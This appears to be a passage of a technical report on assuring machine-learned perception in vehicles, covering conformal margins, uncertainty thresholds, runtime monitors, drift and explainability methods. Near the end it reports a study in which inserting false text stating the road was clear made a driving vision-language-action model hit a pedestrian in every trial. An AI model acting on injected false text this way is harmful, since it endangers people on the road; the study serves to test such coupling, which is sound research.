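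That test used the same kinds of disturbance as the calibration. If snow isn't on the list of conditions, the decision tree may put a snowy image in the same group as a clear one. A complete wrapper also checks whether the model is being used where it was meant to be used. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests using the car's GPS position for this, but the traffic-sign experiment didn't include the check. The researchers also added rain and haze artificially and could set their severity, whereas a car has to measure them.

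The 99.9% confidence also needs some caution, because the calibration images came from only 392 recorded approaches to a sign, with 28 altered versions of each. The images in a group are therefore not independent, and the calculated limit may be too low.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its future outputs. For an object detector, developers can choose a margin large enough to enclose 90% of the objects it finds.

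1. Run the finished detector on data it has not trained on, and collect 99 objects that it finds.
2. For each object, measure how far the sides of the box would have to move outwards to enclose the true box. The largest of the four distances is the error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 pixels.
4. In operation, move every side of each new box outwards by 12 pixels.

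The general rule for n errors and an accepted failure rate α is to take the error with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The reasoning is short. Put the error of the next object together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new object from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the margin is large enough. This works for any detector, however bad, although a bad one needs wide margins.

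The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. Formally, reordering the cases must not change their joint probability. Independent samples from the same operating conditions are exchangeable. The condition fails if the 99 errors come from summer and the next object appears in winter, or if the errors come from 99 successive frames of one drive.

The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose that 5% of frames are in fog and that the enlarged boxes enclose only 40% of the objects there, but about 92.6% elsewhere. The overall coverage is

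0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 92.6% ≈ 90%.

The guarantee holds, yet most boxes in fog are too small. Developers can calculate a separate margin for fog if they have enough foggy examples and the car can recognise fog. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 errors in each set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Stricter targets need far more data. For 99.9% coverage, the rule would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist. The minimum is 999 errors, in which case the margin is the largest of them. A failure rate of one in 20,000 would require at least 19,999 errors.

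### Railway signals and runways

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to railway signals in 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines. They aimed for 90% coverage and achieved 92% to 100%, depending on the detector and the type of margin. On average, the boxes became 1.3 to 2 times as tall and wide. But the guarantee covers only signals that the detector found.

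The researchers then set a harder target: on average, no more than 10% of the signals in an image should lie partly or wholly outside the boxes, including signals the detector missed. For two detectors not adapted to railway images, no margin was large enough, because enlarging boxes doesn't help when the detector has drawn none in an image. A version of YOLOv5m that the researchers had adapted reached the target, but its boxes had to become about 13 times as wide and high. In the first test, the same detector had needed some of the smallest margins, because it drew few boxes and placed them well. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to achieve a low enough risk.

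*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) divides the accepted error between finding, locating and classifying objects. For example, 10% could be split into 2% for finding, 5% for locating and 3% for classifying. The guarantee for finding objects depends on the detector producing enough boxes.

An aircraft landing system may crop the camera image to a box that a detector has drawn around the runway, then look for the runway's corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues tested two detectors with mAP scores of 97% and 98%. When they counted only boxes that enclosed the runway completely, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding conformal margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels to the boxes raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

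The target coverage in that test was only 70%, and the detectors achieved 74% to 77%, so about a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway. Higher coverage would need larger boxes, which make it harder to locate the corners precisely. Zouzou and colleagues also point out that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions in use.

### A lidar threshold in rain and at a distance

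Patel and Jung's *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026) tested what happens when those conditions don't match. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate triggering conditions, the specific conditions that set off a reaction contributing to a hazard. Patel and Jung treated rain and far distance as potential examples. They asked whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in clear weather still keeps wrong detections within the same limit in rain, and whether one chosen for nearby cars does so for distant cars.

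Their detectors were two ensembles of four lidar networks, one for each of the public driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. A car counted as detected only if at least three of the four networks found it. One uncertainty measure used the disagreement between the networks' boxes, and the other used the networks' average confidence. The system rejected any detection with an uncertainty above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that, with 95% probability, the average share of accepted detections in a frame that were wrong stayed below a limit. They then used the same threshold in the other condition and ran a statistical test with three possible results: the limit still held, it didn't hold, or there was too little data to decide.

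They examined transfers between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, repeating each with five random divisions of the data. If every frame is counted as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. At a limit of 1%, a threshold based on box disagreement failed in all five divisions after the move from nuScenes to KITTI. Some changes of distance also caused failures at 1%. Rain caused failures only at the looser, exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

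Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold can easily meet the limit by rejecting almost every detection, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free. But when a correct detection is rejected, the vehicle's planning software receives no information about that car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects. The ensemble for nuScenes found only 40% of the labelled cars even before any threshold was applied.

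The study also shows why AUROC is a poor warning sign. In these three transfers, the threshold no longer met a 10% limit:

| Transfer | AUROC | Wrong detections before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 to 0.85 | 34% to 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 to 0.86 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 to 0.91 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, while the average share of accepted detections in a frame that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones, so it doesn't change when wrong detections become more common or when all the uncertainty values shift. The rain scenes came from different places than the clear ones, so rain may not be the only cause.

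However, frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive, and all 5 showed that the 10% limit held. Choosing a threshold for a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong accepted detection, and testing it requires another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. The failures at 1% are therefore only indications, and the data can't show that any threshold meets that limit either.

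The numbers apply to one type of network, trained for only part of the usual time, so a commercial detector may do better. The sample sizes hold for any detector because they follow from the limit and the required confidence. A developer could record enough data in rain to choose a separate threshold for it. The car would then need a signal that it was raining, and Patel and Jung note that errors in that signal must also count towards the limit.

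## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and degraded performance in operation

A rain signal is a simple runtime monitor, a separate function that tracks the model or its surroundings in operation and can trigger a fallback. Vehicles need monitors because evidence gathered before approval applies only under certain conditions. If the tests covered visibility down to 100 metres, they support using the detector wherever visibility is at least that good, but they can't establish what visibility is during a particular drive. A monitor can estimate it, and when the estimate drops to 80 metres, the car can slow down, hand over to a driver or stop.

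The monitor doesn't improve the detector, and developers have to show that the monitor itself works. It also needs a fallback that is safer than continuing. A train can usually stop on the line, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may cause a crash, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

### Three questions a monitor can answer

A monitor can check whether the vehicle has left its ODD, whether the input is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD), or whether the model's output is likely to be wrong. The answers can differ:

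| Situation | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Output likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car approved for one city drives in a similar city on a clear day | Yes | No | No |
| A person in a dinosaur costume crosses a sunny street | No | Yes | Hard to predict |
| A hedge and fog obscure a sign, as in many training images | No | No | Yes |
| Heavy snow falls on a car approved and trained only for dry weather | Yes | Yes | Yes |

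Unfamiliar inputs do not always degrade a model's performance. Mahin and colleagues trained the object detector YOLO11m only on clear daytime images. It detected cars as well in fog as in clear weather, but much less well at night. A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image would have discarded many good detections of cars in fog.

Answering the three questions also requires different tools. Developers can answer much of the first with GPS, a clock and a rain sensor. The second requires some summary of the training data. For the third, they can use an uncertainty estimate or compare the output with an independent source.

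### How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

The cheapest method uses the model's own output and raises an alarm when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. But a sign classifier has to divide 100% among the signs it was trained on, even when the picture shows a pizza advertisement. The usual formula, softmax, also depends only on the differences between the network's raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 12 and 7 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 6 and 1. Unfamiliar inputs often produce lower raw scores overall, so some detectors use

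log Σ e^(z_k),

where z_k is the raw score for class k. The result is 12.0 for the first pair and 6.0 for the second.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The network turns each image into a list of features z, and developers calculate the average μ and covariance Σ of these features over the training images. The squared distance of a new image is then

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Dividing by the covariance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 units from the mean adds 25 to D² for the first feature and only 0.25 for the second. The method fails when the network's features don't capture what is unusual. For example, a network trained without images of people lying on the track may compute nearly the same features for such a person as for a pile of ballast.

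A third method is to train a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress familiar images into a few numbers and rebuild them. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar input. However, an autoencoder may rebuild a plain grey fog bank very well because the fog has little detail. A distant person also adds little to the total error, even if the autoencoder rebuilds them badly.

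Plausibility checks compare a model's output with other sensors, a map or the laws of motion. They might raise an alarm if radar detects an object where the camera detector finds none, or if a tracked car jumps 20 metres between frames. They can also catch wrong outputs on familiar inputs. Comparing sensors doesn't help when both miss the same object, and maps don't show new obstacles such as a recently fallen tree.

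Developers usually report AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Both metrics depend on which unfamiliar inputs the developers chose for the test. A detector that easily separates road scenes from holiday photographs may still miss a road scene with a mattress in it.

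The safe.trAIn rail project considered reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes necessary to handle corner cases, but Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show it had sufficiently mitigated this concern.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million frames then give these results:

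| | Unfamiliar frames | Familiar frames |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 49,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 949,905 |

Only about one alarm in 530 is true. At 30 frames a second, a million frames take just over nine hours, and false alarms average three every two seconds.

If the alarm scores for familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99, which would be an excellent published result. As in the lidar tests, AUROC does not reflect how common the problem is. Developers also need to estimate how often unfamiliar frames occur on the road, because the share of alarms that are true depends on it.

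Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar frames. With the same bell curves, a threshold high enough to make half the alarms true would catch only about 21% of unfamiliar frames. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm triggers. Saving an image for later inspection does little harm, but a train that makes an emergency stop every few seconds cannot run a service.

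### Filtering over time

A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the probability of five in succession would be

0.05⁵ ≈ 3 in ten million,

so a million frames would produce about 0.3 false warnings instead of 50,000. An unfamiliar scene that lasts a second would still almost certainly contain five alarms in a row. The wait costs at least a sixth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

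False alarms tend to persist, though, for the same reason that missed signs do. If an unusual bridge, for example, causes alarms for the one second it fills the picture, the 50,000 false alarms form about 1,700 runs of 30 frames, and a five-frame filter removes none of them. Waiting for 31 alarms in a row would remove them all, but the car would travel 29 metres first, and the monitor would never report an unfamiliar scene that lasted fewer than 31 frames.

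Developers can measure how long false alarms last in recorded drives and choose the filter accordingly. They can also make the response gradual, so that the car eases off the accelerator after a few alarms and brakes only if the alarms continue. This recovers some of the distance lost to waiting.

### Two monitors on a simulated train

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested two monitors on a simulated train that had to cross a shunting yard and obey its signals. The train used a learned detector (YOLOv8) to detect the signals. One monitor, a safety shield, contained a map of the signals' locations. It ignored detections anywhere else and stopped the train if the detector found no signal where the map showed one.

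The other monitor used certified control. It cropped each detected signal from the image and checked it with conventional image processing, for example by looking for the expected contours. If it could not confirm the signal, it rejected the detection. Software of this kind is small and predictable enough for engineers to certify by established methods.

The researchers ran 500 simulations of each arrangement:

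| Monitors | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance (model units) | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | None |
| Certified control | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |
| Both, but without checks on stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 8,929 |

The train without monitors was perfectly safe because in every run it stopped early at a stop signal that wasn't there, and so hardly moved. A monitor's safety figure therefore means little without a measure of how much useful work the vehicle still does.

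Certified control rejected every false detection but also many correct ones, and adding it to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to a gap between the two monitors. Once the detector has found a permission signal in the expected place, the shield no longer holds the train. If the signal then changes to stop and certified control wrongly rejects the new detection, the train can pass it. The last row supports this explanation, since exempting stop signals from the check restored nearly all of the lost safety. With 500 runs each, chance could account for the remaining difference between 80.4% and 82.8%.

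Even with the best arrangement that let the train make progress, 17% of runs ended in a dangerous situation. The detector produced many false stop signals, and the simulation picked images at random from videos to match the train's position, so these figures don't predict a real train's accident rate. The interaction between the monitors is the more useful result, because testing each monitor alone would not have revealed it.

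### The visibility monitor in Tesla's cars

Tesla developed a monitor for its driver-assistance cameras when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Without radar, the monitor has one fewer independent source to compare with the images. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation of crashes in reduced visibility, and the alleged defect is a failure of this monitor. Because the driver is the fallback, a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to look up and react.

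In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, such an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

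The questions in NHTSA's letter of July 2026 are a good list of what any developer should know about a monitor. The agency asked for the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct non-alarms, the alarm thresholds, and how many training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue the alert, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. To work out from the alarm counts how often drivers get false warnings, the agency would also need to know how common poor visibility is in the test data and on the road.

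Another question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss. The letter notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with the system on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active at impact. If his account is right, a visual alert about poor visibility would have been useless to him.

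Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and Tesla's reply was not public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Outsiders therefore know of crashes in which the monitor failed, but they don't know its error rates.

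### Estimating performance by situation

Developers also need to follow how well a model performs over months of operation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, introduced a method in August that divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is

E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W),

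where a is the success rate assumed before any data arrive and W is the weight of that assumption, here 2. The method also reports an uncertainty, u = W / (r + s + W), which is the share of the estimate that still comes from the starting assumption.

The researchers applied it to a camera detector and labelled images from an American driving dataset. With a starting assumption of 50%, the results for people were:

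| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 0.65 does not show the result in fog. However, the uncertainty of 0.083 is not a margin of error. As with the 5 trucks found out of 22 at night, the true recall could be from 8% to 45%, and the range is wider if several of the 22 people appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in such conditions or prioritizing further data collection there.

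In operation, the vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% probability of rain, the method adds 0.8 of each result to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. If the vehicle misclassified 1% of the clear daytime results as fog at dawn or dusk, it would add about 42 results to the 22 already in that category, and the estimated recall would double to 0.51. Rare situations are the most vulnerable to this error, and they are also where a separate estimate is most useful.

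The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose a detector succeeds on 95% of 10,000 objects, and then a change in the camera reduces its success rate to 80%. After another 1,000 objects, the estimate is still 93.6%. The method also has no count for situations that nobody has defined. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose future work on gradually discounting old data.

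### Drift and shadow mode

Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when electric scooters become common or a camera lens yellows. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, if a railway changes its rules so that workers standing beside the track no longer count as obstacles, an alarm that would have been correct under the old rules is now false.

The safe.trAIn project treated concept drift as irrelevant because the obstacles would not change significantly during a train's lifetime. Zeller and Schnitzer's example is that humans will not evolve in that time. That assumption is reasonable for the definition of a person, but people's clothes and vehicles do change, which is data drift. Methods for detecting data drift exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

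Developers can look for changes in the inputs without labels by comparing this month's brightness, weather or network features with those of the training data. With enough frames, even trivial changes become statistically significant, such as a rise in the share of rainy frames from 10% to 10.1% in a million independent frames. Checking whether a change has harmed performance usually requires labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 93%, a team would need to label about 1,000 independent objects.

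Shadow mode is one way to get operational evidence safely. The detector receives live data from the vehicle's sensors, but a human driver or an older system controls the vehicle. Engineers examine the cases where the detector disagrees with whichever is in control. For example, if the driver of a regional train brakes for a fallen tree and the detector reports a clear track, the detector has missed the tree. Zeller and Schnitzer list shadow mode during normal service and tests on dedicated tracks as evidence that a model can cope with operational data.

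The comparison can't reveal an object that both the driver and the detector miss. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the detector had been in control, because earlier braking would have changed every later frame.

Missing records also weaken any evidence from a fleet. Tesla told NHTSA about limits in its data and labels, and the agency believes these limits may have led to under-reporting of crashes. According to a letter from US Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting also receives no data when a crash disables the car's communication system, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The worst failures are therefore the most likely to be missing.

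### What developers must show again after an update

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually retrain the model, and the new version needs evidence of its own:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Vehicle hazards, ODD, safety requirements | Still valid if the update doesn't change the vehicle's task or operating conditions |
| Data quality | Check all new and relabelled data, and whether the datasets are still independent |
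| Test scores, subgroups, robustness | Repeat, with test data that did not guide the update |
| Calibration and conformal margins | Recalculate from the new model's errors |
| Monitors | Set the thresholds again and repeat the tests of the whole system |
| Record in operation | Reuse only as far as the two versions behave alike |

Retraining a model can make its monitors outdated, which teams can easily overlook because the monitors' code hasn't changed. A detector that measures distance in feature space uses the model's own features. Retraining changes those features, so the detector's old averages and thresholds no longer match the model in the vehicle. An update can also change how often a monitor should intervene. If the new model works well in light fog and the old one did not, a monitor tuned to the old model will keep stopping the vehicle unnecessarily.

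Tests before release may not show whether an update has fixed a problem on the road. In 2025, Waymo recalled the software of its whole fleet because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop signs. It completed the update in November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy. The article doesn't say whether a learned component caused the incidents. Before releasing such a fix, developers should decide how many encounters with school buses they need to observe afterwards. By the rule of three, they would need 300 without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the remaining violation rate is below 1%.

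## Explainability: what explanations can and cannot show about safety

Counting violations after an update shows whether a fix has worked, but not why the cars drove past the school buses. Without knowing why, engineers can't predict what else might go wrong. If a learned function was responsible, they can't find the reason by reading code and need other methods.

Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a model reached its output. The explanation may be an image with the most influential pixels marked in red, a ranked list of factors or a sentence.

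### Who needs an explanation

EASA has nineteen explainability objectives. Nine are for engineers, certifying authorities and investigators, and ten for the people who use the system in operation.

| Audience | Time available | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and assessors | Weeks | Methods that link inputs to outputs and help to find bias and unintended behaviour |
| Pilots and controllers | Often seconds | A clear reason that helps them judge the output, with no more detail than they can absorb |
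| Accident investigators | Months | A record of inputs, outputs and the crew's interaction with the system |

EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. For example, when a system advises an air traffic controller to turn an aircraft left, an engineer may want to know which of the network's features produced that advice, but the controller needs to know that another aircraft is descending through the same level, because the controller can check that on the radar screen.

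The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. A system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should notify the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may only distract the crew, and EASA accepts that it can come afterwards. If a good explanation reveals a malfunction, the pilot should trust the system less.

EASA asks for enough recorded data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of events. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep the data without power. With the recorded inputs and a copy of the model, investigators can rerun the moments before an accident and change one thing at a time. A plain log can be enough. In the Tempe crash, investigators could see most of what had gone wrong from the record of changing classifications, without any of the methods below.

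### How the main methods work

**Gradient saliency maps.** Let f(x) be the score that a detector gives for "stop sign" in image x. For each pixel value xᵢ, the method calculates the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes as that value rises, and displays the sizes of the gradients as a heat map. This takes little more computing than running the detector.

A gradient shows only how small changes to the image affect the score. Suppose the score rises with the amount of red in the image until 10% of the image is red, then levels off. In an image that is 20% red, the gradient for red is zero, even though the detector would find nothing without the red. A variant called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

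Developers can also use **perturbation**, covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the score falls. LIME, a well-known tool, makes many random variations of an input, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation, but they hold only near that input, and someone has to decide what counts as near. Covering a patch can also create an image unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

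**Shapley values.** This method, which comes from game theory, divides the score among the features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. With two features A and B, the contribution of A is

φ_A = ½ · [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the model's score when only those features are visible. Take two hypothetical networks that look for helicopters:

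| Visible features | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Triangular rotor pylon | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rotor blades | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For network 1, the pylon's contribution is

½ · (0.60 − 0.05) + ½ · (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.625,

and the same calculation gives 0.275 for the blades. Together they make 0.90, which is exactly the difference between seeing both features and seeing neither.

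Network 2 has the same Shapley values, 0.625 and 0.275. But if a score above 0.5 counts as a detection, network 1 reports a helicopter whenever a triangle is present, and network 2 does not. The averaging removes this difference, which matters for safety. The number of feature combinations also doubles with every added feature, so exact values for 20 image regions need about a million runs of the network. Tools such as SHAP therefore use samples or shortcuts.

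**Concept-based tests.** A heat map may highlight a helicopter's pylon without showing whether its shape or its texture mattered, a problem that Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). A concept-based test can separate the two:

1. Collect images of triangular objects and a set of random images.
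2. Run the network on both sets and record its features at one layer.
3. Find the direction in feature space that best separates the two sets.
4. For each helicopter image, calculate whether a small step in that direction raises the helicopter score.

If it does so for 90% of the helicopter images, and random directions do so for about half, the network is probably sensitive to triangles. However, someone has to think of testing for triangles first.

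A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with the other aircraft 500 feet higher, there would have been no alert". These explanations work well when the input is a few meaningful numbers. In a photograph, the smallest change that alters the output is usually an adversarial pattern that people can't see, so developers have to limit the search to realistic changes, such as removing a parked van.

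**Models that are interpretable by design.** People can read a small decision tree, or a linear formula with fewer than ten meaningful variables, without any extra method. EASA's *CoDANN II*, the report of a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean, rates such models as almost fully transparent. It excludes them, however, on the assumption that they would not perform well enough for its camera-based applications. Even a tree becomes hard to understand when its branches depend on individual pixels, such as whether pixel 40,312 is brighter than 97. The uncertainty wrapper described earlier is a workable compromise because it uses a readable tree to assess a neural network.

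### A traffic cone taken for a helicopter

The joint project's test case was Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft, then in development. One network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the training images showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon is triangular, much like a traffic cone. The project's report gave this as an example of the undesirable links between input and output that explainability methods can identify.

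Explanations are best at finding wrong cues like this. From the error alone, an engineer learns that the network confuses cones with helicopters, which looks like a minor nuisance in the air. The link to the pylon suggests that other triangular objects could also cause false alarms and, more dangerously, that the network may miss helicopters with a differently shaped pylon. A test set with no cones and no helicopters other than R66s would reveal neither problem.

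The explanation is still a hypothesis, but engineers can test it. They can erase the pylon from pictures of an R66 and see whether the score falls sharply, or paste triangles into pictures of empty sky and see whether it rises. If the hypothesis holds, they have found a gap in the training data and can add pictures of other types of helicopter.

Finding no strange cue shows much less. *CoDANN II* reviews methods that display a network's filters or generate images that the network scores highly, and concludes that they are useful as sanity checks but don't guarantee correct behaviour. For example, noisy filters may indicate too little training, but tidy ones don't show that training was sufficient. If an engineer examines 200 heat maps and finds nothing odd, the model may still rely on a strange cue in other images, and the method that produced the heat maps may be wrong.

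### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises two checks on explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on data with shuffled labels. In both cases the model loses what it had learned, so its explanations should change substantially. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the random-weights check.

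*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that a map that traces edges may look coherent but have nothing to do with the model's decision. An assessor who sees a pedestrian's outline highlighted in red may conclude that the detector has found the pedestrian, even though a network with random weights would produce the same outline.

Newer methods give mixed results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, but the maps from SplitLRP hardly changed (the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00). The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did depend on the model. After full randomisation, the regions they selected barely overlapped the original ones (IoU of 0.042).

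The verdict can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, fully randomised a network and got a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the old and new maps, where 1 means the same pattern. That looks like a clear failure. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the values in such a map are positive. Two completely unrelated maps with an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of

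1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96.

Passing both checks is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Another common test starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in the order of importance given by the map. If the map is right, the model's score should rise quickly. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well on similar tests even though their maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, so the paper interprets their scores cautiously.

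Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. On one retinal scan in the same study, gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow region near the bottom, while other maps were much more diffuse. Some of these differences are legitimate, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change to the input and occlusion measures the effect of removing part of it. They are a danger for a safety case because a developer can try several methods and submit the map that looks most sensible. An assessor should ask the developer to choose a method and justify it before anyone has seen the maps. Larger networks won't necessarily give better explanations, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size.

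### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, output a planned path and a sentence stating a reason for it, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Anyone can read the sentence, but it explains the path only if the path depends on it. Even without that dependence, the two may agree because the model produces both from the same camera image.

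Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, separated the two possibilities by replacing the text in a driving simulator. In the ORION model, the text agreed with the driving more often than in the other two models tested, but its meaning hardly affected the driving. One text associated with braking shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81.4%. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it in 90.4%.

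NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the vehicle fell 20 metres behind its normal progress within six seconds. They then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials with the false text, but always stopped without it. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

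When a model acts on the text it generates, that text explains its actions more accurately, but an error in the text can then cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues consider the sizes of these effects to be upper limits, because Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recorded real driving. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path about 19% as far as blanking its cameras did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a harmless paraphrase. The researchers also checked whether paths ended on the side that the unaltered text had named:

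| Model and dataset | Texts naming left or right | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but they may understate the model's performance because the comparison uses the sideways position of the path's end and doesn't appear to correct for bends. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. AutoVLA's high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since deleting its text changed the path more than altering the text's meaning did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient.

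More encouragingly, when Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, the model's new text no longer mentioned it. However, the new path did not always match the new text.

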